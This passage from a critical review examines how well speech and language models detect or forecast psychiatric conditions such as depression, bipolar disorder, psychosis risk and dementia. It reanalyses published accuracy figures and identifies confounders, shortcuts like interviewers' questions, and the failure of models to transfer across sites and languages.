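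At the threshold Lai and colleagues used, the model identified only 27.5 percent of the bipolar patients, while correctly ruling out bipolar disorder in 90 percent of the others. Its inputs also included whether a person had ever been in a psychiatric hospital. In this sample, labelling everyone with a past psychiatric hospital stay as bipolar would identify 51 percent of the bipolar patients and correctly rule out 75 percent of the others. That is a higher balanced accuracy than the model's (0.63 versus 0.59), without analysing any speech. The model's AUC suggests it would do better at another threshold, but the published figures don't show how much the speech added.

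The recordings of people with major depression were also almost four times as loud on average as those of people with bipolar disorder. Both groups were in remission, so this difference is strange, and it may come from the distance to the microphone. Yamaguchi and colleagues discarded 2,900 volume-related features because they couldn't standardise that distance. Lai and colleagues classed people as in remission if they scored up to 12 on a mania scale, while Yamaguchi and colleagues treated 8 or more as a sign of manic symptoms. Some of the bipolar patients who paused less may therefore have been mildly manic.

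| Comparison | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar and healthy (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | 60 and 99 | 0.92 |
| Bipolar and healthy (Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues) | 121 and 38 | 0.79 |
| Bipolar and unipolar depression, phone calls | 121 bipolar | 0.58 |
| Bipolar and major depression, in remission (Lai and colleagues) | 41 and 150 | 0.81 |
| Bipolar: depressed and in remission (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | 23 and 17 | 0.76 |
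| Bipolar: manic or mixed and depressed (Yamaguchi and colleagues) | 15 and 27 | 0.57 |

Researchers have compared bipolar disorder with schizophrenia more often than with any other illness. Zaher and colleagues found that bipolar patients' speech was usually less impaired than that of people with schizophrenia but more impaired than that of healthy people, a pattern they call a "ladder of severity". This pattern is of limited use for diagnosis, because someone with severe bipolar disorder and someone with mild schizophrenia could have similarly impaired speech. Their review found no study comparing bipolar disorder with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or borderline personality disorder, all of which doctors may need to rule out.

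### Post-traumatic stress, anxiety, autism and suicide risk

In E-DAIC, PTSD can go unnoticed in the comparison group because a veteran with PTSD and a low PHQ-8 score counts simply as not depressed. If a model flags that veteran as depressed, the error looks the same as flagging a healthy person. Testing a marker of PTSD requires one comparison group of people who lived through similar events without developing PTSD and another of people with depression. Without the first group, the model may just learn to recognise talk about combat or assault.

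Anxiety is harder to study because the labels are less reliable, as the DSM-5 field trials showed. Many people also have both anxiety and depression. A study that reports how well a score predicts anxiety should therefore also report how well it predicts depression. A score that predicts both equally well is probably measuring distress.

In *Universal speech foundation model for psychiatric assessment*, Ando, Crabeil and colleagues (2026), who work for the company Callyope, tested one speech model on depression, suicidal thoughts, anxiety, insomnia and fatigue. Without training on the particular disorders, the model had an average balanced accuracy of 51 percent, which they describe as 70 percent better than existing methods. Those methods must then have scored about 30 percent, when guessing on a yes-or-no question would give 50 percent. Some of the tasks probably had more than two possible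 answers, so it is unclear how far 51 percent is above chance. The separate accuracy figures in their conference abstract, from 70 to 93 percent, are all for depression, so they don't show whether the model can tell an anxious person from a depressed or tired one.

Some autistic people speak with a flat or unusual intonation, so a depression model that associates a flat voice with low mood could flag them whenever they speak. Comparing a recording with the same person's earlier ones would help, because depression changes how someone speaks, while autism is lifelong. A model for detecting autism should be tested on whether it can distinguish autistic people from those with ADHD, a language delay or social anxiety, not just from typically developing children, because specialists mostly assess people who already have some difficulty.

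Suicide risk occurs in many conditions and isn't itself a diagnosis, so the right comparison group is people who are equally ill but not suicidal. Nobles and colleagues came close to this by comparing text messages from suicidal and depressed periods, and their model wrongly flagged 44 percent of the depressed periods as suicidal. The study was small, but the figure suggests how much harder it is to distinguish suicidal people from depressed people than from healthy ones. Online platforms that try to detect suicide risk face the same difficulty among far more people.

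### Forecasts from children's speech

*Natural language processing of youth speech predicts psychopathology across adolescence* (Antonacci, Giampetruzzi and colleagues, 2026) tried to forecast mental health problems up to six years ahead from interviews about stressful events with 204 children aged 9 to 13. About 41 of the children later had a mood or anxiety disorder. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Analyze Children’s Speech to Predict Future Mental Health*, which reprints a Stanford University release, calls the models "very accurate" and says they outperformed a panel of human experts.

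The experts, however, rated how much stress each child had experienced and didn't forecast anything. The table starts with a model that used these ratings and demographic information, then adds four kinds of language measure, one at a time. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Information used | AUC | Later cases flagged (of 41) | False alarms (of 163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and stress rating | 0.704 | 26 | 47 |
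| Plus word categories | 0.732 | 28 | 46 |
| Plus individual words | 0.735 | 32 | 62 |
| Plus topics | 0.709 | 26 | 48 |
| Plus sentence embeddings | 0.729 | 28 | 45 |

Adding language raised the AUC by at most 0.03, which is smaller than the uncertainty in each AUC (about ±0.08). With sentence embeddings, the model found two more cases and raised two fewer false alarms. These results are probably too favourable, because Antonacci and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on these children, and their table reports no test on children held out from training. Language was more useful for predicting later mental health overall, where it explained more than twice as much variation as the human-rated risk factors. But every model in the table includes the experts' stress rating, so the table doesn't show how well a phone recording alone would predict a disorder.

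The researchers also listed the sentences that their embedding model associated with the highest and lowest risk. The high-risk list includes accounts of violence and exclusion, and the low-risk list includes mentions of sports and school clubs. The low-risk list also includes "Therapist, psychologist, psychiatrist?" and "Antidepressants, stimulants, lithium?", which look like the interviewer's questions. Neuroscience News reports that mentions of therapists were among the strongest signs of resilience, but interviewers asked every child about treatment and may have given examples mainly to children who had never been treated. The high-risk list includes "Okay, and what happened with them?", a natural follow-up when a child has described something bad. Some of the apparent signal may therefore come from how the interviewer reacted.

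Because the study combined mood and anxiety disorders, it cannot show which one a child will develop. In *Speech and Language Markers as Longitudinal Predictors of Youth Mental Health*, Sellier Silva, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) found 11 earlier studies that forecast depression, psychosis or ADHD in young people, but none on bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, eating disorders or substance use that met their criteria. Some of the studies recorded parents describing their child. Criticism by the parent forecast depression in one study and ADHD in another, so it may be a sign of trouble at home that precedes several disorders.

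### Medication and other confounders

A confounder is something other than the condition that affects speech and differs between the groups. Medication is the hardest to remove because people with a diagnosis usually take it. All of Yamaguchi and colleagues' patients took psychiatric drugs, and 72 percent took antipsychotics. For most of their models, they found no sign that medication affected the scores. But among patients in remission, those on antipsychotics had "bipolar" scores 1.17 standard deviations higher than those who weren't. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a random patient taking antipsychotics would score higher than a random one not taking them about 80 percent of the time. The drugs may have changed their voices, or patients with a more severe illness may have been more likely to be taking them. Recording people before they start treatment would help to separate these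 explanations, but Zaher and colleagues report that unmedicated bipolar patients have not been studied.

Medication can confound a comparison even when both groups are patients. People with schizophrenia and people with depression usually take different drugs, so a model that separates them may be detecting the drugs' effects on language rather than the conditions.

Low education can look like illness when a model relies on vocabulary or sentence length. *Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia* describes a study in which automated speech measures differed by education, income and race among people who all had schizophrenia. Researchers can match groups for education fairly easily. Stein and colleagues found no significant link between education and their measures in the Russian sample, but they note that testing so many measures made a link hard to detect.

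People speaking a second language may pause to find words, use simple sentences and repeat the vocabulary they know, and a model could misclassify these habits as signs of depression or dementia. Zaher and colleagues list multilingual patients and immigrants among the groups that bipolar researchers haven't studied. Researchers could test for this error by recording bilingual people in both languages. Their health is the same in each, so a large difference in scores would have to come from the language.

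Someone with hearing loss may misunderstand a question and give an answer that seems unrelated, as in the tangential speech of psychosis. They may ask the examiner to repeat instructions, which could look like forgetfulness in a memory test. A hearing check before the recording would identify many of these people. Fatigue is harder to handle because it can be a symptom of depression as well as the result of a night shift, a new baby or, as in Wiley and colleagues' study, pregnancy. Recording the same people when rested and when tired would show how much a model's score depends on sleep.

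### A general signal for triage

A marker that can't tell one condition from another could still be useful for triage (deciding who should see a clinician and how soon). If a model labels someone with an anxiety disorder as depressed, that person probably still needs help, and the clinician can make the right diagnosis. A general signal may also be more reliable than a specific one. The measures that Stein and colleagues found most consistent across tasks were mostly ones that didn't distinguish psychosis from depression.

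In the children's study, the model that used individual words along with the other information flagged 94 children, 32 of whom later had a disorder. A clinic using it would have to follow up about three children for each future case, compared with five if it chose children at random. But the model without language did about as well, with 26 future cases among the 73 children it flagged. A triage tool has to improve on the information a clinic already has, including the answers to a short questionnaire.

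Triage also works only if the same next step suits everyone flagged. A full assessment is sensible whether a person has depression, anxiety or psychosis, but prescribing an antidepressant to everyone flagged is not, because some of them will have bipolar disorder. In a psychiatric clinic, where nearly everyone is distressed, a signal of general distress is little help in deciding who needs which treatment.

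Zaher and colleagues see the most promising use between appointments, when repeated recordings of a bipolar patient could prompt an earlier assessment. The clinician already knows the diagnosis and needs to know whether something has changed. Comparing a patient's speech with their own earlier recordings also controls for stable differences between patients, such as education, accent and long-standing hearing loss. A new prescription or a bad night's sleep could still cause a false alarm.

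## Stated symptoms and unstated signs

A model can infer that a person has hallucinations from a stated symptom, such as "I hear voices". It can also estimate that someone is depressed from an unstated sign, such as slow speech or a flat tone, even if that person says they feel fine. Doctors similarly distinguish between the symptoms a patient reports and the signs a doctor observes.

A model that scores stated symptoms can save a clinician time, though a questionnaire covering the same symptoms may work as well. The model will also miss people who hide their symptoms or don't notice them. A model that detected unstated signs could help identify those people.

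A past diagnosis is harder to classify. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, reproduce part of an interview in which Ellie asks about past diagnoses of depression. The participant says they were diagnosed at about age ten and stopped therapy as a teenager because it wasn't helping. The PHQ-8 covers only the past two weeks, so this history is not a current symptom, but it is still evidence of current depression because depression often comes back.

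A simple way to distinguish stated symptoms from unstated signs is to ask whether a written summary of the person's answers would include the information. It would include a participant's childhood diagnosis, so a model that uses the diagnosis is relying on what the participant stated. Hesitations count as unstated signs because the summary would leave them out.

### The interviewer's questions

In the same interview, a model can also predict depression from Ellie's side of the conversation alone. Once the participant has mentioned the diagnosis, Ellie asks how long ago it was, whether they still go to therapy and why they stopped. Someone who had never had depression would get different questions.

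Burdisso and colleagues trained two kinds of model on 107 DAIC-WOZ interviews and tested them on 35 others, 12 of them with depressed participants. One was Longformer, a language model for long documents, and the other was a graph network that links each interview to the words in it. They trained one version of each on the participants' words and another on Ellie's. For the combined result, a person counted as depressed only if both versions flagged them. The error counts are calculated from the published F1 scores.

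| Words used | Longformer, macro-F1 | Errors (of 35) | Graph network, macro-F1 | Errors (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's | 0.72 | 9 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Ellie's | 0.84 | 5 | 0.88 | 4 |
| Both | 0.79 | 6 | 0.90 | 3 |

The graph network classified only one more person correctly from Ellie's words than from the participants' words. That difference is too small to show that the questions are more informative than the answers, but it is striking that they do about as well. Most of the information comes from the second half of the interview, where Ellie asks about mental health. Longformer scored 0.84 using only Ellie's words from that half and 0.60 using only those from the first half. In the interview about the childhood diagnosis, the graph network did not use the question about the diagnosis itself and relied on four other questions, including follow-ups. This makes sense because Ellie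 can ask anyone about a diagnosis but asks the follow-ups only after certain answers.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger effect in ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 depressed patients and 52 controls. Although the interviewers were told to say as little as possible, models trained only on their words had a macro-F1 of 0.98 (Longformer) and 0.97 (graph network), compared with 0.79 and 0.93 for models trained on the participants' words. The graph network relied on prompts about family, work and the past week, which aren't about symptoms. One possible explanation is that the interviewers spoke differently to patients and controls.

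The shortcut worked less well on the official DAIC-WOZ test set, where the graph network's macro-F1 using Ellie's words was 0.62, down from 0.88 on the development set, and Longformer's was 0.53. Watawana and colleagues had chosen the versions that did best on the development set, which probably explains part of the drop. A model that depends on Ellie's script would be even less useful to a clinician who asks different questions.

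Ishikawa and Duke also gave their language model Ellie's questions, but they argue that it couldn't have learned this shortcut because it wasn't trained on the E-DAIC labels. That rules out learning which of Ellie's questions go with depression in this dataset. However, the input still included what participants said about past diagnoses and therapy, and the model could have used those answers as evidence of current depression.

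### Passages about symptoms

Ishikawa and Duke also tested how much their trained models depend on talk about symptoms. They used a smaller language model to rate short passages of each participant's speech from 0 to 3 by how directly each passage concerned depression, then compared the trained models' scores for symptom-dense and symptom-light passages from the same person.

The text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average for the symptom-dense passages, while the audio model's was 0.004 lower. Among the 132 people with data for both models, the difference between the two models' shifts was 0.41, and it was positive with every random seed the researchers tried.

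A person's diagnosis doesn't change between two passages of one interview, so the rise must come from the content of the passages. It also can't be confined to people with depression. If the scores of all 86 depressed participants had jumped from 0 to 1, the other 189 would still need an average rise of

$$\frac{0.422 \times 275 - 86}{189} \approx 0.16$$

to produce the overall figure. The text model therefore also raised its scores when people without depression talked about related subjects.

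The audio model's similar scores for both kinds of passage don't show that it detects something deeper, because a model that had learned nothing would also score them similarly, and adding sound did little for accuracy on E-DAIC. It would be more informative to test whether the text model can separate depressed from non-depressed people using only the symptom-light passages. Ishikawa and Duke don't regard the text model's signal as invalid, since what people say about their mood, sleep and suicidal thoughts matters in a clinical interview. But the signal is weak evidence that the model has found subtle signs in their language.

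*DepressionAgent* (2026) describes a system that detected depression in video blogs with 92.4 percent accuracy. Removing explicit depression terms from the transcripts lowered accuracy to 90.2 percent, and removing every sentence that contained one lowered it to 86.9 percent. The system therefore doesn't depend only on those terms. However, people can describe hopelessness or sleepless nights without using them, so the remaining accuracy may still come partly from stated symptoms.

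### The same people in two interviews

*"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. The researchers interviewed 110 people at an American university twice in one session. The first interview covered each person's life history, including education, relationships, health and plans. The second asked ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. The researchers then used language models to work out the ten answers from each transcript. The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo.

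| Measure | Symptom interview | Life-history interview |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the number of symptoms reported | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| F1 for individual symptoms | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Correlation with the PHQ-9 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

In the symptom interview, the model read the same answers that determined the correct score. Li and colleagues call this a "mirror" evaluation and argue that it tests reliability, meaning whether the model can act as a second rater. It doesn't test how well the model detects depression from other evidence. The participants filled in the PHQ-9 separately, and the symptom interview had no advantage when the model was judged against that questionnaire. The interviewers' scores correlated with the PHQ-9 at only 0.58, so even a model that copied them perfectly would have done little better.

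Other studies with very high agreement also test how well a model scores interviews. *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation* describes a model that rated individual symptoms from interviews built around the same rating scale and matched clinicians' ratings 79 to 88 percent of the time. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, ChatGPT-4o scored interviews with ten simulated patients on the Hamilton scale. Its intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when ratings match perfectly, was 0.97, compared with 0.99 for experts.

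The life-history interview included questions about sleep, appetite and mental health, so it doesn't test unstated signs alone. Leaving out the sleep or appetite item made little difference to the correlation, but participants could mention other symptoms too. Many of the model's false alarms came from treating past distress as current. A childhood diagnosis of depression could lead to the same error.

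Some of the model's apparent misses were symptoms that didn't show up in the transcript it read. One participant said in the life-history interview that they ate healthily and weren't picky, then reported a change in appetite in the symptom interview. A human reading only the first transcript would have had no evidence of that symptom either.

### Scoring interviews for psychosis risk

Clinicians identify people at clinical high risk of psychosis through interviews that can take up to two hours and require special training. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could score these interviews. They ran 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on university computers so that the interviews didn't go to an outside company.

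The 678 transcripts came from 373 participants in the AMP SCZ programme, 78 percent of whom had joined as high-risk participants and the rest as healthy controls. Each transcript covered only the first 30 minutes of an interview about 15 kinds of experience, such as suspiciousness or hearing things. A model rated the severity and frequency of each kind from 0 to 6, using the relevant section of the transcript and a scoring guide. A visit counted as high risk if the ratings for any section met the criteria. The table shows results for three models on the 556 visits used for classification: the most accurate, a smaller one that Zhu and colleagues consider practical for clinics, and one of the weakest.

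| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3n, 4 billion | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Flagging every visit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The last row requires the base rate, $\pi$, which follows from the best model's results:

$$0.802 = 0.934\pi + 0.580(1-\pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi \approx 0.63$$

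About 349 of the 556 visits were positive. The best model found 326 of them and missed 23, but it also flagged 87 of the 207 negative visits. The small Llama model flagged all but about ten visits and still had an F1 of 0.78, because F1 doesn't count visits correctly classified as negative.

The low specificity may come partly from the rule that a single section is enough. Healthy participants got through 13 sections on average in the half hour. If a model wrongly gives a qualifying score to a share $f$ of those sections, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

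$$1-(1-f)^{13}$$

If $f$ is 4 percent, this comes to 41 percent, close to the best model's false-alarm rate of 42 percent. A model could therefore score nearly every section correctly and still flag about two in five healthy people.

Two experts examined the 15 sections where the models and the human raters disagreed most. In eight, the models had treated ordinary experiences as illness. For example, a model might give a high suspiciousness score to someone worried about being bullied. In four others, the person had mentioned a symptom that belonged to a different section. The experts sided with the models in two cases, and the last was a misreading. About 3 percent of the best model's written summaries also contained an invented detail that affected the score, usually that an experience was distressing or disrupted daily life.

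The intraclass correlation between the best model's severity ratings and the researchers' ratings was 0.74. Agreement was much higher for hearing things (0.86) than for erotomanic ideas (0.20), which are a person's unfounded beliefs that someone else is in love with them. This fits the distinction between stated symptoms and unstated signs, since a person can report hearing a voice, but a rater has to judge whether a belief about someone else's feelings is unfounded.

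Sensitivity for individual sections also varied by site. More than half of the sites differed by over 0.10 from Melbourne, the largest site. Sensitivity in Hartford was 0.38 lower than in Melbourne (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.66). Differences in how staff recruit and interview people might explain this, but some sites had few participants. Sensitivity differed less by ethnicity and first language.

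The label in this study came from the same interviews that the models analyzed. Because the transcripts stopped after 30 minutes, Zhu and colleagues reassessed who met the criteria using only the human ratings for the completed sections. The study therefore tests whether a model can score an interview that a trained person has already conducted, not whether it can predict who will develop psychosis. Zhu and colleagues also warn that accuracy may be lower in clinics, where people who aren't at high risk often have other psychiatric conditions.

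### Structured and open interviews

Chen, Horga and Escola (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores in Patients At-Risk*, used a more independent label from the same programme. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini transcripts from 409 high-risk patients and asked it to predict scores on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which staff had completed separately on the same day. The transcripts came from either the structured interview about psychosis risk or open conversations.

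For English speakers, the correlation between predicted and actual totals was 0.58 for the structured interviews and 0.39 for the open ones. In the open interviews, the model's average total was 28, compared with a true average of about 38. The lowest possible total is 24, so the model had detected hardly any symptoms. Chen and colleagues suggest that it scored anxiety, guilt and low mood too low because patients in open interviews often didn't mention them. In the structured interviews, the model was better at predicting symptoms that patients report than those a clinician has to observe.

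Chen and colleagues conclude that the model approaches human reliability, because its ICC of 0.73 for structured interviews is close to the 0.70 from an earlier study of human raters. But they used the ICC for an average of two ratings, which is higher than the ICC for a single rating. The single-rating equivalent is 0.73/(2 − 0.73), or about 0.57. The earlier study didn't specify which version it used, so the comparison is uncertain.

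The model also predicted the latest score for each of 153 patients with more than one visit. Repeating the patient's previous score gave a typical error of 7.2 points. The model did worse than that when it had only the new transcript, but its error fell to 6.3 points when it also had the previous transcript and score. New interviews seem to add information about change, but the patient's last score is the more important input.

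### Language models and clinicians

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers. A trained actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia in three unscripted interviews. The clinicians watched one or more of the videos, and the models read the transcripts. Both groups judged whether each of 100 symptoms was present, absent or impossible to assess. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the correct answers.

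| Interview | GPT-5.1 | Average clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Mania | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.68 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview tied for the best overall accuracy, measured as the share of symptoms judged correctly, not the share of correct diagnoses. None of GPT-5.1's advantages over the average clinician was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Its reported accuracy is probably also too high, because Lenz and colleagues picked it as the best of ten models on the same three interviews.

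GPT-5.1's answers were the majority vote of three runs, so it is fairer to compare them with the clinicians' most common answer than with the average clinician's. The clinicians' most common answer was wrong for 69 of the 300 judgments (an accuracy of 0.77), and GPT-5.1's answer was wrong for 84 (0.72). As a group, the clinicians did better than the best model, though they had the advantage of seeing and hearing the patient.

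That advantage mattered most for unstated signs. Nine of the symptoms, such as blunted emotion and restlessness, depend on observation. GPT-5.1 marked these as impossible to assess in 17 of 27 cases, and in the schizophrenia interview it got all nine wrong. Declining to rate them was often sensible, since the model had only a transcript. Clinicians more often made the opposite mistake of judging a symptom present or absent when the interview didn't give enough information.

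### What language models have changed

Earlier systems needed hundreds of labelled interviews to learn to score symptoms. A language model can do it from a written scoring guide and point to the words behind each rating. It can also work across languages. In the study by Chen and colleagues, structured interviews in languages other than English, mostly Spanish and Korean, gave a correlation of 0.54, close to the English result. Language models can rate some unstated signs too. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes work by Pugh and colleagues in which language models matched experts at rating coherence and tangentiality, although the models' ratings varied between runs.

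Most of these results come from old models. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, Llama 3.3 from 2024, and GPT-5.1 from 2025. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of model can matter. In it, language models interviewed 345 simulated patients, covering 23 disorders, who revealed a symptom only when asked about it. Llama 3.3, the best model in the psychosis-risk study, reached the right diagnosis in 41 to 46 percent of cases, using nearly all of its 20 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 76 to 77 percent and used only seven or eight turns. Newer models would probably also score finished transcripts better, though that is a different task from choosing questions.

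Having a model interview real people is a bigger change than having it do the scoring, because it could save a trained interviewer's time. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra interview 101 volunteers in Persian. Two psychologists then read the transcripts and judged whether each supported a possible diagnosis. A version of the model with a notepad, expert-written guidance and diagnostic criteria agreed with their judgments in 39 of 49 cases, compared with 34 of 52 for a version with simpler instructions. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

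The psychologists based their judgments on the model's interviews. If the model didn't ask about a symptom and the volunteer didn't mention it, the psychologists couldn't take it into account, and they and the model could agree on the wrong answer. A separate clinical interview with the same volunteers would reveal such omissions. Newer models may ask better questions, but the label used to test them still has to come from outside the conversation they are scoring. None of these studies shows that language models can predict who will become ill.

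## New speakers, languages and places

Transfer is how well a trained model works on people or in conditions not in its training data. Any test on new people measures transfer to some degree, but tests vary in how much else changes. The table below lists the tests roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Test | What changes besides the speakers |
|---|---|
| New people from the same study | Almost nothing |
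| A later date at the same place | Staff, equipment, treatments and the events people talk about |
| Another site | Rooms, microphones, interviewers and how patients are recruited |
| Another task | What people talk about, for how long and to whom |
| Another language | Words, grammar and sounds, and usually the site as well |

Most accuracy figures in this field come from the easiest test, which uses new speakers from the same places as the training data. Even a study with many sites may not test its model at a new site. In the ten-site study of schizophrenia symptoms, for example, every site contributed people to both the training and the test data.

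Some researchers call a method generalizable if it works after being retrained on a new language. Tao and colleagues took a method developed on Italian speech, retrained it on Mandarin recordings and described the good result as cross-linguistic generalizability. Their result is evidence that the method works in both languages, but a clinic without its own labelled recordings needs a model that works in its language without retraining.

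### When the threshold no longer fits

A model can rank new people well and still misclassify most of them. Suppose a model's scores average 0.6 for depressed people and 0.4 for healthy people, with a standard deviation of 0.12 in each group, and it flags anyone above 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80. A new clinic uses a different microphone, which raises everyone's score by 0.2. Sensitivity rises to 0.99, but specificity falls to 0.20, so the model flags four out of five healthy people. The AUC stays at 0.88 because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order.

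A change of task could have the same effect. Cohn, Weakley and Lanzi (2025), in *Speech rate as a biomarker of cognitive impairment in technology‐directed tasks*, point out that people speak more slowly to devices than to other people. If a dementia model uses slow speech as a warning sign, a threshold set on conversations with an examiner could be wrong for speech to a voice assistant.

In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained models on English and Mandarin recordings and tested them on ten Mandarin speakers, five of them depressed. Two versions of one model had an AUC of 0.80, but one identified only one of the five depressed speakers and the other only two.

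### Depression models on other datasets

Ishikawa and Duke took two public depression models and applied them, unchanged, to other datasets. Both models had done very well on new people from their own datasets. The first is a text model trained on CMDC, a set of Chinese interviews. It converts each answer into an embedding, estimates a probability of depression from it and averages the probabilities across answers. Its F1 on CMDC was about 0.95. The second combines a voice model with a text model and was trained on ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews. Its macro-F1 on ANDROIDS was 0.955. The table shows the AUC on each dataset.

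| Tested on | People | Chinese text | Italian voice | Italian text | Italian combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC (Chinese) | 78 | 0.98 (own data) | 0.768 | 0.288 | 0.630 |
| MODMA (Chinese) | 36 | 0.672 | 0.482 | 0.378 | 0.425 |
| PDCH (Chinese) | 62 | 0.422–0.564 | 0.625 | 0.468 | 0.520 |
| ANDROIDS (Italian) | 116 | 0.468 | own data | own data | own data |
| E-DAIC (English) | 275 | 0.579 | 0.518 | 0.553 | 0.524 |

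The Chinese text model had a macro-F1 of only 0.265 on MODMA, the score it would get by giving all 36 people the same answer and being right about 13. Its macro-F1 of 0.238 on E-DAIC matches calling all 275 participants depressed, while its scores on PDCH match calling nobody depressed. The threshold that worked on CMDC was apparently far too low for E-DAIC and far too high for PDCH.

A better threshold would help only where the model still ranks people well. On MODMA, the AUC was 0.672, so a better threshold could improve the results somewhat, though with 36 people the AUC is uncertain by nearly 0.2 either way. On PDCH, the AUC was close to or below chance at every severity cutoff, so no threshold would work well.

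Combining voice and text stopped helping the Italian model on all three Chinese datasets, where its voice part alone ranked people better than the combination. The text part had an AUC of 0.288 on CMDC, so it usually gave healthy people higher depression scores than depressed people. That part relies on a language model for Italian sentiment, so Ishikawa and Duke warn against concluding from this result that text models in general transfer badly. They treat the cross-language tests as supplementary and say the external datasets are too small to establish why each model failed.

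But language can't be the whole explanation. The Chinese text model also did badly on Chinese data, and the Italian voice model had an AUC of 0.768 on one Chinese dataset but 0.482 on another. The datasets also differ in interview questions, definitions of depression and recording conditions. In ANDROIDS, the interviewers' words alone separated patients from controls almost perfectly, and a model that had learned such a cue couldn't rely on it in other datasets.

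Still, models may transfer less well between some pairs of languages than others. Tao and colleagues cite voice models that transferred reasonably well between German, Hungarian and Italian, and one trained on English that was only 48.72 percent accurate on Mandarin. In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes one word from another, so speakers have less freedom to vary it with their mood. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) reports that voice models lost only a modest amount of accuracy when both the language and the group of patients changed.

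### Dementia across languages

Pérez-Toro and colleagues trained dementia classifiers on 117 English speakers from the Pitt corpus and tested them on 94 Spanish speakers in Chile. Both groups described the Cookie Theft picture. The timing features included pauses and speech rate. The word features covered parts of speech, how precisely people named things, and how far apart in meaning successive words were.

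| Features | AUC, English speakers | AUC, Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The best model in English was therefore not the best in Spanish. The same pattern appeared when the researchers predicted patients' scores on the MMSE, a 30-point cognitive test. Predictions from timing had a correlation of 0.43 with the real scores in English and 0.39 in Spanish. Predictions from word features had a correlation of −0.31 in Spanish, so patients with higher predicted scores tended to have lower real ones.

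Timing could plausibly serve as a marker across languages, since searching for a word takes time in any of them. Background noise in the Pitt recordings can't explain the Spanish result, because learning to recognise that noise would not help a model classify the Chilean recordings. But the Chilean patients were on average almost six years older than the Chilean controls, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Speech slows with age, so age may account for part of the AUC of 0.75. Each Spanish AUC is also uncertain by about 0.10 either way.

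In *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech*, Abdelhalim, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) report more impressive results across four languages. They trained a multilingual text model on three languages at a time and tested it on the fourth. F1 was 0.76 for English, 0.71 for Arabic, 0.61 for Hindi and 0.96 for Chinese. They also report an F1 of 0.82 for the four languages combined, but that model was trained on all of them.

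These figures are weak evidence of transfer. The Arabic and Hindi transcripts are translations of the English ones in the Pitt corpus, so no Arabic or Hindi speakers took part. The researchers also report that their Chinese data included nobody without dementia. Testing on such data can't produce false positives, and a model that labelled everyone as having dementia would get an F1 of 1. If the other figures are F1 for the dementia group, labelling everyone this way would score about 0.72 in English and Arabic and 0.77 in Hindi, which the model beat only in English.

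Overlap between datasets can make transfer look easier than it is. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reports that models trained on English datasets usually kept a weighted F1 above 0.70 or 0.80 on other datasets. Two of its examples, the Pitt corpus and ADReSS, share speakers. Unless the researchers removed the shared speakers, a test between those two would partly measure how well the model recognizes people from its training data. The same study found poor transfer between languages. Results for autism on French and Dutch recordings were so poor that the researchers left them out of their comparison.

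### Schizophrenia in new languages and tasks

People with schizophrenia tend to speak more slowly and with less variation in pitch. In *Acoustic Patterns in Schizophrenia*, Parola, Simonsen and colleagues (2018) set out to combine the existing studies. They noted that clinicians rated patients' voices as severely altered, while acoustic measurements had given weaker and more variable results.

Parola, Rybner and colleagues (2023), in *Vocal markers of schizophrenia*, tested whether models that detect schizophrenia from voice work in a new language, using more than 4,000 recordings in Danish, German, Mandarin and Japanese. F1 scores were between 0.70 and 0.80 for new speakers of the language a model was trained on, but close to chance for speakers of a different language.

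The researchers also tried training on several languages at once, and combining models trained on one language each. In the 2023 report, these approaches gave an F1 of 0.55 to 0.60. Parola, Jessen and colleagues (2024) later analyzed 217 patients and 221 controls who spoke Danish, German or Chinese. Their paper, *Vocal markers of schizophrenia*, reported an F1 of about 0.50 for these approaches, roughly what tossing a coin for each person would give with groups of nearly equal size.

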